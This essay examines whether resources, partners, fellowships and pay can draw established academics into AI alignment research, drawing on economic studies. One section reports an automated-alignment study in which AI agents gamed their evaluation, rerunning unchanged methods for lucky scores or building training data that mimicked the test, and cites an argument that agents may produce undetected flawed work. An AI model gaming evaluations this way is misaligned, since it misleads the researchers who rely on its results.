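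This is the best available evidence that a partner can supply something a larger budget doesn't. But it concerns established relationships, and a new one might take years to become as valuable. Co-authors who had only appeared beside the star in the middle of an author list, which in the life sciences usually means they had little contact, had no apparent net loss. A funder who adds a famous adviser's name to Brandt's project and arranges two video calls a year should therefore expect little. The study measured how much people published, not whether a partner could persuade them to change field.

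The Nazi regime dismissed many distinguished scientists from German universities, but Fabian Waldinger (2012) found no evidence that the colleagues who remained in their departments became less productive. This seems to contradict the results above, but teamwork may have been less important in the 1930s, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) suggest in *How stars matter*. The studies also looked at different groups. Waldinger studied people in the same department, while Azoulay and colleagues studied co-authors, wherever they worked. Sharing an institution made no detectable difference to the American co-authors' losses. The two studies suggest that Brandt would gain more from a partner in another city who works on her question than from an eminent colleague nearby who doesn't.

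Local stars may matter more for whom a department can recruit next. In a later study, Waldinger (2016) found that the dismissals caused large declines in departments' output because the departments could no longer attract other successful scientists. Agrawal and colleagues studied the arrival of stars, defined as scientists above the 90th percentile for citation-weighted publications, in 140 departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008. At different times, 106 of the departments recruited a first star from elsewhere, and the researchers compared their output before and after the star arrived with trends in the other departments.

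Output per scientist rose by about 46% after the star arrived, excluding the star's own papers. Most of that increase came from new recruits. The average quality of people who joined later, measured by their earlier papers weighted by citations, rose by about 64%. The output of people already in the department showed no clear change overall. The 9% of incumbents who had previously cited the star's work roughly doubled their output, and much of their gain seems to have come from working with the star directly. Other incumbents' output fell by an estimated 16%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that hiring and money may have shifted towards the star's topic.

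The outcome also depended on the department's prestige. The estimates imply that incumbents' output fell by about 46% in the top 25 departments and rose by about 9% in the others. The quality of joiners also improved more outside the top 25. An alignment funder who pays for a chair would therefore probably achieve more at a mid-ranked department than at one that already attracts excellent people.

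Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about concluding that hiring a star improves later recruiting, because a department might use a large gift both to hire the star and to recruit better people afterwards. They found no sign that output was already rising before the star arrived, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also point out that when one department gains recruits, another often loses them. An alignment chair that attracts three people who would have studied alignment elsewhere helps its department but adds very little to the field.

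The study is a little discouraging for someone already in the department, such as Brandt. The incumbents who benefited had shown an interest in the star's subject before the star came, and the others gained nothing measurable. Brandt works on compression, so she would be in the second group. Hiring an alignment expert might help a colleague who was already reading alignment papers, and bring in new people, without redirecting anyone else.

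### Fellowships for newcomers

The Anthropic Fellows Program provides a mentor, an income and compute. Anthropic's call for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026 offered $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for compute. Over 17 weeks, that comes to about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in compute. Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, so the scarcest thing the programme offers is the attention of Anthropic's researchers. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them.

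When Anthropic announced the programme, it expected 10 to 15 fellows and wanted to help "mid-career technical professionals" move into AI safety. It observed that many talented people were interested but unsure how to make the change. The programme has since grown to more than 200 fellows and now suits people starting their careers at least as well. Applicants need no doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. A place on the programme no longer always means alignment research. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, advertised it to students in September with five tracks, one of which was making machine learning systems run faster.

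More than 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and more than 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic, which is impressive for a four-month programme. But cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) quotes an estimate that Anthropic accepted only about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. People who get through such a selective process might well have published something, or found a job in the field, without the fellowship. Mentors and newcomers can produce research quickly together, but we can't tell from these figures how much of that research would have happened anyway.

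MATS runs a similar 12-week fellowship. According to a MATS announcement, fellows receive a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute, plus housing, meals and mentoring. The stipend may suit a student with few expenses but would be a large pay cut for a professor.

### Residencies for senior people

In late 2026 both organisations were recruiting established researchers. The Anthropic Residency invites professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers, with or without a background in machine learning. Residents get a mentor, time to study, a compute budget and access to frontier models, and Anthropic hopes they will then work on AI full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Anthropic argues that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more as models improve, and that senior people often already have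 it.

The Bridge track of the MATS residency is for experienced people who are new to AI safety. The MATS announcement mentions machine learning professors and established academics who are considering a sabbatical. Professors can take up to two years and may be able to attend part-time. Newcomers begin with an orientation week and a short project that connects their expertise to safety, and a placement service helps them find a position afterwards.

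| Programme | Length | Pay | Compute | Who sets the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year | About $15,000 a month | Mentors propose, fellows choose |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year | A dedicated budget | Anthropic's researchers, with regard to the resident's interests |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | No preset cap | The resident |

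Professors do not have to choose between collaborators and pay at either residency. With two months of summer pay, Brandt earns $249,264 a year. At MATS she would earn between $94,000 less and $36,000 more, unless her university continued part of her salary during the leave. Anthropic would pay 29 to 84% more than her present monthly rate, so accepting its offer would not test the preference premise. Joining MATS at the bottom of its range would be evidence for the premise, because she would be giving up substantial income for the time, compute and colleagues. But that evidence would come from only one person, who had already decided to look at AI safety.

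The pay also suggests that the organisers do not expect resources alone to attract senior people, even though Anthropic has some of the best research inputs in the field. Anthropic pays fellows about $200,000 a year, on top of close mentoring and generous compute, and offers residents at least $150,000 more because they are more senior. It may be matching what such people earn in industry.

There are no results yet. The Anthropic Residency's current round closed on 22 November 2026, and the first MATS residents will start in early 2027. The number of professors will be small, because MATS accepts at most 30 people a year across three tracks and Bridge is also open to postdocs, policy experts and industry researchers. Anthropic has run a similar programme before. *Resident*, an older Anthropic advertisement, offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months with a mentor, but it was not aimed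 specifically at professors.

A new graduate needs a well-defined project, frequent supervision and a first paper. A professor like Brandt can already design experiments and write papers, but she has to learn which alignment questions are open, which methods have failed and whom to believe. A few weeks of intensive conversation might teach her most of this. Her group would still be an obstacle, because it is in another city and its members have their own careers to think about. She could fit six weeks at Anthropic into a summer. A six-month stay with MATS would require at least two months in London, Berkeley or Washington, and someone else would have to teach her courses.

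Senior people also have more to lose from becoming beginners. Agrawal and colleagues describe research by Groysberg and others on star security analysts, whose performance fell when they changed firms, but fell less if they moved with members of their old team. The decline was lasting for analysts hired to start a new activity and temporary for those hired to reinforce an existing one. Investment analysis is very different from computer science, but the research suggests that a residency for Brandt alone may be a poor use of her skills. Also paying for a student to come with her would preserve some of the group's working habits, and two people would understand the new subject when she returned home.

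Programs differ in how much control they give residents over their topics. Anthropic's residents work on problems that its own researchers have outlined, which protects newcomers from bad choices but may not appeal to people used to setting an agenda. MATS lets residents keep their own agendas and describes its advisers as "a resource, not a line of oversight", but a MATS panel reviews evidence of their progress after each block of research, typically 12 weeks. A tenured professor used to working without a supervisor might find either arrangement irritating.

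Alignment research also competes for people with other work that offers the same inducements. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Fellows get mentors, colleagues and access to frontier models, and use them to test and improve how well Claude reasons in their fields. Some of that work may help make models more reliable, but much of it would make them more capable. A philosopher who accepts because of the excellent colleagues and high pay is therefore not necessarily moving into alignment.

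### AI agents as research labour

AI agents can now do some of the work that Brandt wants an engineer to do. Chen and colleagues built a system in which five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct one fault, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open-weight model. The agents read the literature, wrote and tested training code, and posted the results for the others to read. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one H200 GPU. The agents could not see the test questions, and a separate program checked that they had not used forbidden data.

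For all ten faults in the study, the leading method improved on the untrained model in a test that the agents had never optimised for. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

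The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from each attempt and Chen and colleagues selected the best of roughly 150, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The study is better evidence that agents can run a long series of experiments cheaply. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API use, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, just within Anthropic's standard $1,000 research credit. Training 150 methods would take 75 GPU-hours, or less than a day on four H200s, plus scoring time. The code is public, so a professor would not have to build the system from scratch.

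This makes routine engineering help less valuable to offer than it was a few years ago, and API credits more valuable, because credits can now buy labour. Agents may eventually do much of the work of moving software to a new cluster or restarting failed runs, though the study did not test those tasks. Someone still has to decide what the agents should aim for and whether to believe the results. In the study, people chose and validated the benchmarks and built the safeguards against cheating. The monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but in some it created training data that imitated the test. A professor new to alignment might mistake such a trick for a real improvement.

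Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well, which casts doubt on the value of expert advice. When several good benchmarks already measure a fault, an experienced adviser may add little to what an agent can find in the literature.

Many alignment problems have no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of the research are hard to supervise, and that agents could, without trying to deceive anyone, produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents detect. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned a system. If the argument is right, cheap agents make a knowledgeable partner more useful on these problems, because Brandt would have many more plausible results to check.

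Agents also don't solve the shortage of model access. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early, unreleased version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Brandt could pay for the same agent but could not repeat the experiment without the unreleased model.

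## Whether researchers value resources above pay

The typical American professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. This estimate comes from the most direct test so far of whether researchers value resources above pay, and it suggests that most professors do not when the resource is something money can buy. They are more likely to prefer a resource to a raise if it saves them time or if no salary could buy it. The evidence on AI researchers is harder to interpret because the companies that pay them best also own the most compute.

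### What a choice between two jobs reveals

Suppose two similar universities in the same city want to hire Brandt. One offers $200,000 a year and four GPUs, and the other offers $170,000 and 64 GPUs. If she takes the second job, the 60 extra GPUs must be worth at least $30,000 a year to her. If she would have turned it down at $150,000, they are worth less than $50,000. Her choice would still not support the preference premise if the extra GPUs cost the university $200,000 a year, because she values them at less than a quarter of their cost.

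Brandt's personal price for the GPUs can also differ from the compensating wage differential across the job market. Sauermann and Roach separate the two in *The Price of Silence*, a study of scientists who consider giving up the right to publish. If 40 of 100 scientists would give it up for nothing and the other 60 would want an extra $50,000 a year, firms that forbid publishing can hire 30 from the first group without paying a premium. If the firms need 50 and can't tell who wants what, they have to offer everyone the $50,000. The market differential is therefore zero in the first case and $50,000 in the second, even though the scientists' preferences are the same.

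Like the firms that need only 30 people, an alignment programme with ten places can succeed by recruiting the few professors who most value the resources it offers, even if the typical professor would rather have a raise.

### Accepting lower pay in order to publish

A simple comparison of salaries can hide how much pay scientists give up for good research conditions, because the best scientists tend to get both better conditions and better pay. Suppose a strong scientist can earn $150,000 at a firm that lets her publish or $170,000 at a secretive one. A weaker scientist has offers of $100,000 and $115,000 from the same two firms. If the strong scientist chooses to publish and the weaker one takes the higher salary, the firm that allows publishing appears to pay $35,000 more, even though it offered each of them less than the secretive firm did.

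Scott Stern avoided this problem in "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person. As Janger and Nowotny (2013) explain in *Career choices in academia*, he collected offers made to 164 postdoctoral biologists in the United States. Firms that gave their scientists more freedom to do and publish science tended to offer lower pay, but Stern could detect this only by comparing each person's own offers. Because the offers were real, the study is unusually good evidence that scientists give up income for research conditions. However, the biologists were early in their careers, and the condition he studied was scientific openness. No known study has made the same comparison for compute or access to AI models.

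Later research found that scientists vary widely in their willingness to give up publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Almost no amount of money would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists, some of whom even seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

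The 2014 survey also suggests that the scientists a funder most wants may insist on both good pay and good conditions. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability, or who had trained at top institutions, demanded more money to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire when the employer allowed publishing.

Researchers' reasons for accepting lower pay may also affect how long they stay. Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist who accepts less pay because publications will help her career may later ask for more money or leave. The same could happen with compute: a professor who takes a pay cut for GPUs because she loves the research may stay for decades, while one who wants an impressive publication record has a reason to move on once she has it.

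### What professors would give up for research money

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked 4,003 professors at major American research institutions to imagine that their university would guarantee each of them an extra $250,000 of research funding over five years in return for a lower salary. Each professor then stated the lowest salary she would accept in that trade. Another version of the question offered $1 million.

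The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding. At that rate, $1 million of funding over five years is worth $100,000 of salary, or $20,000 a year. Answers varied considerably, but a professor values funding above pay only if they would give up more than a dollar of salary for a dollar of funding.

Bertolotti and colleagues used the answers to estimate a model of what professors care about. In the model, raising the average professor's salary from the 10th percentile to the 90th increases her well-being by roughly 60%. A similar move up the range of guaranteed research funding adds only a few percent.

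The offers were hypothetical, and only 3.3% of the professors who got the email completed the survey. But respondents and non-respondents had similar records of grants and publications, and a statistical test gave no evidence that people with unusual preferences were more likely to take part. As one would expect, professors who anticipated spending more time raising money would give up more salary for guaranteed funding. The survey also included a question about home internet access, to detect people who overstate or understate what they would pay for anything, and this explained little of the variation.

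A larger problem is that the sample covers every field from medicine to the humanities, and only 17% of the professors were in engineering, mathematics and related subjects. According to the model, funding contributes most to research in chemistry and engineering, so computer scientists might well value it at more than 10 cents on the dollar. Respondents may also have been thinking of their current projects, as in the surveys about compute.

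The foundation offers Brandt a package costing $100,000 a year. If she resembles the median professor, $100,000 of flexible research money would be worth $10,000 a year to her, and the package may be worth less because the foundation has already chosen what it contains. If changing topic feels to her like losing $15,000 a year, she would turn down the package but accept the $100,000 raise. To persuade her with research funding alone, the foundation would have to offer at least $150,000 a year, assuming she values each additional dollar equally.

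The package may still be worth offering. Since the foundation can't easily raise her salary, it may have to choose between a larger package and a professor who already finds the topic interesting. Even $10,000 of value is a bonus to someone who sees the change as a gain.

### When resources can beat a raise

Professors' own spending gives reason to doubt that many of them prefer research money to salary. A professor who valued another dollar in the lab above another dollar at home could spend some of her salary on GPUs. Professors sometimes pay for small research expenses themselves, but few buy servers.

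Tax creates an exception. If Brandt paid a third of her $100,000 raise in tax, she would have about $67,000 left for compute. If she planned to spend all of it on her lab, she would do better with the foundation's package. But very few people would spend a whole raise that way, and Brandt certainly would not if she had two children at college.

The argument fails for things that Brandt can't buy, such as access to an unreleased model or the sustained interest of an expert on deception. Bertolotti and colleagues asked only about funding and administrative duties, so their 10-cent figure should not be applied to such offers. The premise may be true for some of them, but testing it would take a different survey.

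Giving researchers more time is also promising. The median professor in the survey would give up $68 to do one hour less of administrative work. Relieving her of three hours a week for 50 weeks would be worth $10,200 a year to her, about the same as $100,000 of research funding. If an assistant could do the work for $40 an hour, the relief would cost $6,000 and be worth more to her than a $6,000 raise. This is the clearest case in which help with research could be worth more than a raise of equal cost, and it requires no GPUs. However, a funder cannot easily take over committee meetings or other duties that the university requires the professor to do herself.

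### Choosing between whole jobs

Professors seldom receive an offer that changes only their salary and research budget. Janger and Nowotny therefore asked 6,425 established researchers, about a third of them in the United States, which of three job descriptions was most attractive. The jobs differed in 12 ways, including salary, teaching, research funding and the quality of colleagues. A computer combined these features at random, so the researchers' choices revealed how much salary they would trade for each one.

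An extra $1,000 of annual salary raised the odds that a respondent would choose a job by 4%. A colleague among the world's top five in their field raised the odds by 62%, compared with a department that had nobody in the top 50. About 12 increases of 4% compound to 62%, so such a colleague was worth roughly $12,000 a year. The table shows the value of other improvements, calculated in the same way.

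| Improvement in the job | Net annual salary that established researchers would give up |
|---|---|
| A colleague in the world's top five instead of none in the top 50 | About $12,000 |
| Good instead of poor availability of outside grants | About $11,700 |
| University funding for all of one's research instead of a quarter | About $11,000 |
| No obligation to spend three quarters of research time on a predecessor's topic | About $6,600 |
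| Five percentage points less of working time spent on administration | About $2,500 |
| A country with the same quality of life instead of a worse one | About $23,700 |

The salaries in the descriptions ranged from $45,000 to $85,000 after tax, so $11,000 was a substantial sum. The research funding would probably cost far more. If a lab spends $200,000 a year, funding the remaining three quarters of its work costs the university $150,000. An excellent colleague may be better value, since everyone in the department can benefit from her.

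The dollar amounts are rough because the survey mistakenly left out the currency, so respondents in Poland and California may have imagined very different salaries. The order of the conditions is more reliable than the amounts, and it supports the idea that established researchers care about collaborators at least as much as funding.

Researchers valued freedom from a predecessor's topic at $6,600, which is relevant to any offer with conditions attached. They disliked having to continue someone else's work, but many would do it for a modest sum. A funder's topic could be more appealing than a predecessor's, or less appealing if it is further from what the researcher knows. Either way, the condition reduces the value of the resources offered with it.

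### Larger grants or longer ones

Funders can also make a grant last longer. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used the same national survey of professors to find out how much professors value an extra year of funding. They asked 4,175 professors to compare two grants from a hypothetical donor. The shorter grant lasted two to five years and had a fixed value. The longer one lasted six to ten years, and the professors said how large it would have to be for them to like both grants equally.

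The shorter grant was worth an average of $782,000 over three and a half years, and professors would on average accept an eight-year grant instead if it was worth at least $607,000. Myers and Tham estimated from all the answers that the average professor would give up roughly $50,000 for each additional year. When grants were below about $500,000, professors were reluctant to give up much money for more time.

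This experiment compares one feature of a grant with another, so it doesn't show whether professors prefer grants to salary. It does suggest that they rely on finding more money later. A funder who spreads $200,000 over four years instead of two, hoping to keep Brandt in alignment research, may make the offer less attractive to her.

Research money is also partly pay. Asked how they would spend a hypothetical grant, the surveyed professors allocated an average of 18% to their own salaries, 34% to other people's and 21% to equipment or supplies. The share for their own salaries was slightly higher for larger grants. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the median professor values research funding at only 10 cents on the dollar, since 18 cents would go to her as salary. Perhaps much of that money replaces pay she expected to get from another source, or frees her from teaching without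 raising her income. In any case, professors who apply for a large grant may not be motivated by the research inputs alone.

### The pay gap in AI

AI researchers can now earn far more in industry than almost any university could pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. In 2001, a researcher at the threshold of the top 1% earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in academia. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The industry figure excludes gains on shares and unexercised stock options.

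Leaving academia also paid well for people outside the top 1%. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who changed universities, because people often get a raise when they change jobs. Three years after the move, the pay of those in industry had risen 63% relative to the pay of those who changed universities. If one person from each group had earned $120,000 before moving, and the one who changed universities now earned $130,000, the one in industry would earn about $212,000. The premium was 23% among scientists in all fields.

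The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s, and most of those who moved were younger. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. The sample includes some doctoral students as well as professors, so it is weaker evidence about established researchers than its size suggests.

AI researchers who leave universities for companies usually get more compute as well as more pay, so employment records alone can't show which one attracted them. For example, if a university offers $200,000 and four GPUs and a company offers $400,000 and 1,000 GPUs, a researcher who cares only about pay and one who cares only about compute will both choose the company.

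Where researchers moved hints that resources mattered. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After that, researchers under 40 moved more often to firms over 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. The annual rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues argue that large technology companies had the data and computers to exploit the new design. But the same advantages let those companies earn more from a good researcher, and therefore pay her more.

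Jobs with more compute don't come with lower pay, although the theory of compensating differentials might lead one to expect it. Researchers may be willing to accept less pay in return for better computers, but a company with 100,000 GPUs also has more to gain from hiring someone who can use them well. Competition among such companies raises pay by more than the appeal of the computers lowers it. Separating the two effects would require repeating Stern's method with AI researchers who have several offers that differ in both pay and compute.

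Researchers who leave academia also publish less, and many scientists value publishing. Three years after the move, their publication rate was 64% lower relative to researchers who changed universities, although they patented much more. Part of the 63% pay premium may compensate them for publishing less. A company that let researchers publish freely could perhaps pay them somewhat less, as in Stern's study, though the best researchers would probably still be expensive.

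Some people seem to want both pay and resources. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia, and had a weaker "taste for science". If AI researchers are similar, the people most attracted by compute may also be the most likely to leave for a company that offers compute and a much higher salary.

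### The reasons AI researchers give

Surveys can also help separate pay from compute by asking researchers why they would change jobs. In CSET's 2022 survey of AI researchers, most academics did not cite compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

The answer is evidence against the idea that compute is the main attraction of industry, at least for researchers who were still in academia in 2022. That group excludes anyone who had already left for compute. The answer also doesn't show that these academics would have left for money, or that they would refuse compute that let them stay at their universities.

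For an earlier CSET report, *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot asked 254 recent graduates what makes a job attractive. All had written AI-related doctoral dissertations at leading American programmes. Between 64% and 70% rated each of four things as extremely important: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and the ability to pursue their research interests. About half rated salary as extremely important. Access to compute and data was among the least important factors, though a majority still considered it at least somewhat important.

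These researchers ranked some working conditions above pay, but not compute. They thought large companies were most attractive for salary, compute and data, and academia for its colleagues, technical challenges and freedom to pursue one's interests. An alignment funder who offers GPUs to academics is therefore competing with companies on one of their strengths. If the funder also dictates the topic, the offer may take away some of the freedom that attracts researchers to academia.

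These rankings are weaker evidence than a choice between two jobs, because a graduate can rank colleagues above salary and still refuse to give up $20,000 for better ones. People may also forget to mention a resource that all their serious options provide. The survey ended in January 2020, before the recent growth in the cost of AI experiments, and its respondents were at the start of their careers. International graduates working in the United States were more likely than US citizens to name salary as one of the main considerations in their first job after the doctorate (61% compared with 41%).

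### Recruiting with computing power

Some of the best-known job moves in AI involved several inducements at once. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a start-up to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students. Akcigit and colleagues recount that this came early in a wider movement of AI research towards firms with a lot of compute. Google gave Hinton money and computers, and he kept two collaborators, so we can't tell from his decision alone which of these he would have given up.

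Meta made compute an explicit part of its recruiting in 2025. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said its new superintelligence lab would have more compute per researcher than any other company, and that candidates asked for plenty of GPUs and few people to manage. But the press reported that some of Meta's pay offers exceeded $100 million, so the company evidently did not expect GPUs alone to attract candidates, though they may have cared a great deal about them.

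Compute might matter more to these candidates than to most professors because they were already so well paid. Someone who expects to earn $20 million may hardly notice another $100,000, but could immediately notice a week's delay to her experiments. Brandt, on a salary of $203,943, would notice both, so the preferences of a few rich researchers are a poor guide to what would motivate an academic.

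In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the following four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also argued that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and he joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

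Leike's complaint shows that a shortage of compute can frustrate an established alignment researcher even at one of the world's best-equipped companies. It doesn't show that compute was decisive in his move, since he had other objections and his new employer also offered colleagues he could expect to agree with. It also isn't evidence of whether compute draws people into alignment, because he had already worked on the subject for years.

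His experience also points to a practical weakness of compute as an inducement. A promised share of a company's computers is much harder to verify than a monthly salary payment. The promised compute can also become a smaller share of the company's total. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold after July 2023, 20% of the original amount would have been 2% of the new total. A researcher who gives up pay for compute would be wise to get the number of GPU-hours and the dates she can use them in writing.

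## Whether better access to tools changes what scientists study

According to the direction premise, a professor changes topic when a funder ties an input, such as GPUs, to alignment. But she could accept the GPUs and carry on with her old research. Surveys test the premise poorly, because it is easy to say that one would drop a half-finished project. Economists have better evidence from natural experiments, in which a research tool suddenly became cheaper or easier to use for reasons outside most researchers' control. They compare changes among the affected scientists or tools with changes among similar ones over the same years. In these cases, many scientists took up the new tool, but apparently often for questions close to their existing interests, and drawing them further away with grant money is very expensive.

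### Who uses a tool once it is cheap

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox mice let biologists turn off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice were prone to cancer and other diseases. DuPont's licence required yearly reports on experiments, limited the sharing of mice between colleagues, and gave the company a claim on revenue from any resulting product. Very few universities signed it. Making a mouse from scratch took a lab at least 18 months. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to let academics use both kinds of mice without paying royalties.

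*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) examined what followed the agreements by comparing citations to 130 papers that introduced DuPont mice with citations to 2,041 papers that introduced mice the agreements did not affect. Citations indicate use because researchers who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it. Most of the comparison mice were made with a technique that the University of Utah had also patented, but the university never enforced its patent.

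After the agreements, the DuPont mice gained about 30% more citations a year than the comparison suggests they would have had without them. The effect grew from 22% in the first few years to 43% later. Most of the increase came from labs that had not used the mouse before. Citations by senior authors new to a mouse rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among its earlier users could have been chance. The research subjects also changed. Keywords that had never appeared in work on a given mouse became 26% more frequent. Familiar keywords did not become more frequent, although they should have if scientists had only done more of the same research.

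The kind of research that grew depended on which obstacle the agreement removed. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and citations to them in basic-research journals rose by 120%. Many labs could already get Onco mice but risked legal trouble if they used them for applied work, and the growth in citations to those mice was in applied journals. In the version published in 2016, Murray and colleagues also reported that open access did not reduce the creation of new mice.

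These results concern established scientists, since the last author of a biology paper is usually the head of the lab. But a scientist using a mouse for the first time may already have been working on the same topic. A cancer biologist who had studied one tumour for ten years would count as a new author the first time she used a Cre-lox mouse to study it, and might add new keywords to that mouse's record. The study therefore shows that scientists used the mice for a wider range of questions, but it does not show that any of them changed the questions they studied. Some labs may also have swapped a comparison mouse for a DuPont one, which would exaggerate the measured effect.

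Satellite images raise the same difficulty. The American Landsat programme has photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and forbade buyers to share them. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study of change in three areas needs at least six images, so the minimum cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

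Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, compared parts of the world that had many usable satellite images by 1985 with parts that had few because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper access should matter more where there were more images to buy. After 1995, publications about the well-covered areas grew by a factor of three relative to the others, and highly cited publications by a factor of six.

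Newcomers to Landsat did much to broaden the use of its satellite images. Papers written only by newcomers introduced 3,982 places that nobody had studied with the images before, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one experienced user. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. Much of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and from outside the rich countries. One new topic was a disease that freshwater snails spread in China.

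The evidence on topics is weaker than the evidence on paper counts because it has no comparison group. Nagaraj and colleagues also do not separate doctoral students from senior scientists who were new only to Landsat. Their distance measurements suggest that newcomers used Landsat to pursue their own interests. Newly studied places outside the United States were on average 3,196 kilometres from the authors' home; the average would have been 5,799 if experienced users had done the work. Someone who already studied snail-borne disease could continue doing so with satellite images, which had become useful for studying snails.

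That is encouraging for a funder who wants to enable people, though less so for one who wants Brandt to give up compression. The first funder might enable a psychologist who studies lying, for instance, who might apply her own questions to language models once that was cheap and easy.

### How far researchers moved when a tool became easy

To see whether researchers change direction, a study has to follow the same people before and after they gain access to a tool. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) did this with computer scientists and electrical engineers, whose fields are closer to AI than biology or geography. In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people control video games by moving their bodies. A week later a Spanish student released software that let any computer read the sensor's data. Earlier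 3D cameras had cost $10,000 to $20,000, and researchers had to write complicated programs to interpret the pictures. Kinect did much of that work automatically, so even a novice could use it for research.

The study compared papers from the four years before Kinect's launch with papers from the four years after. It followed 12,549 insiders, who had already published on motion sensing, and 9,590 outsiders, who began only after the launch. Furman and Teodoridis matched both groups with researchers who had similar earlier records but did not work on motion sensing. To measure breadth, they used an algorithm to sort each year's abstracts into about 50 topics, based on words that tend to occur together. They then counted how many topics each researcher's papers covered.

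Outsiders went from publishing 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while the researchers matched to them for comparison fell from 1.09 to 1.02. Relative to that group, outsiders gained 0.68 papers a year, or about 65%. The number of topics they covered also rose by 65%. Insiders gained only 9% in papers and 8% in topics. One outsider who had worked on sound waves began to detect seizures in infants by combining audio with video.

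The near-identical rises in papers and topics call for caution, because a researcher who writes more papers will cover more topics even if she chooses them exactly as before. When Furman and Teodoridis counted each topic only once per researcher, the outsiders' increase in topics was 43%, smaller than their increase in papers. They also measured how far each year's topics lay from the previous year's, but that score also rises when someone covers more topics. Some of the apparent change in direction may therefore result from higher output.

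A more serious weakness is that the outsiders were, by definition, people who had taken up motion sensing. The results show how the work of those who entered the field changed, but not how likely a typical researcher was to enter it. As a rough guide, fewer than 6% of the about 170,000 researchers with no recent work on motion sensing published on it in the four years after the launch, and some of them would have done so without Kinect.

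Those who did move seem to have added a topic rather than replaced their old ones, since their papers on other subjects rose by 36% relative to the comparison group. Even an added topic would be valuable to an alignment funder, and 6% of AI researchers would be many people. But the 6% figure comes from a tool that was extremely cheap, easy to use and useful for many purposes.

The sample includes only people with at least three papers in the four years before Kinect, so it excludes beginners but mixes professors with doctoral students. Beginners, who have no earlier topic to leave, also took up motion sensing more often after the launch. The share of authors new to the database who entered with a paper on motion sensing rose from about 1% before the launch to roughly two and a half times that by 2014.

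### What it costs to move a scientist with money

None of these tools came with a condition about topic, but NIH funding often does. In a targeted competition, the NIH typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Scientists can instead propose whatever they like through the NIH's open channel, so their decisions reveal how they weigh money against a change of direction. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these decisions to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics.

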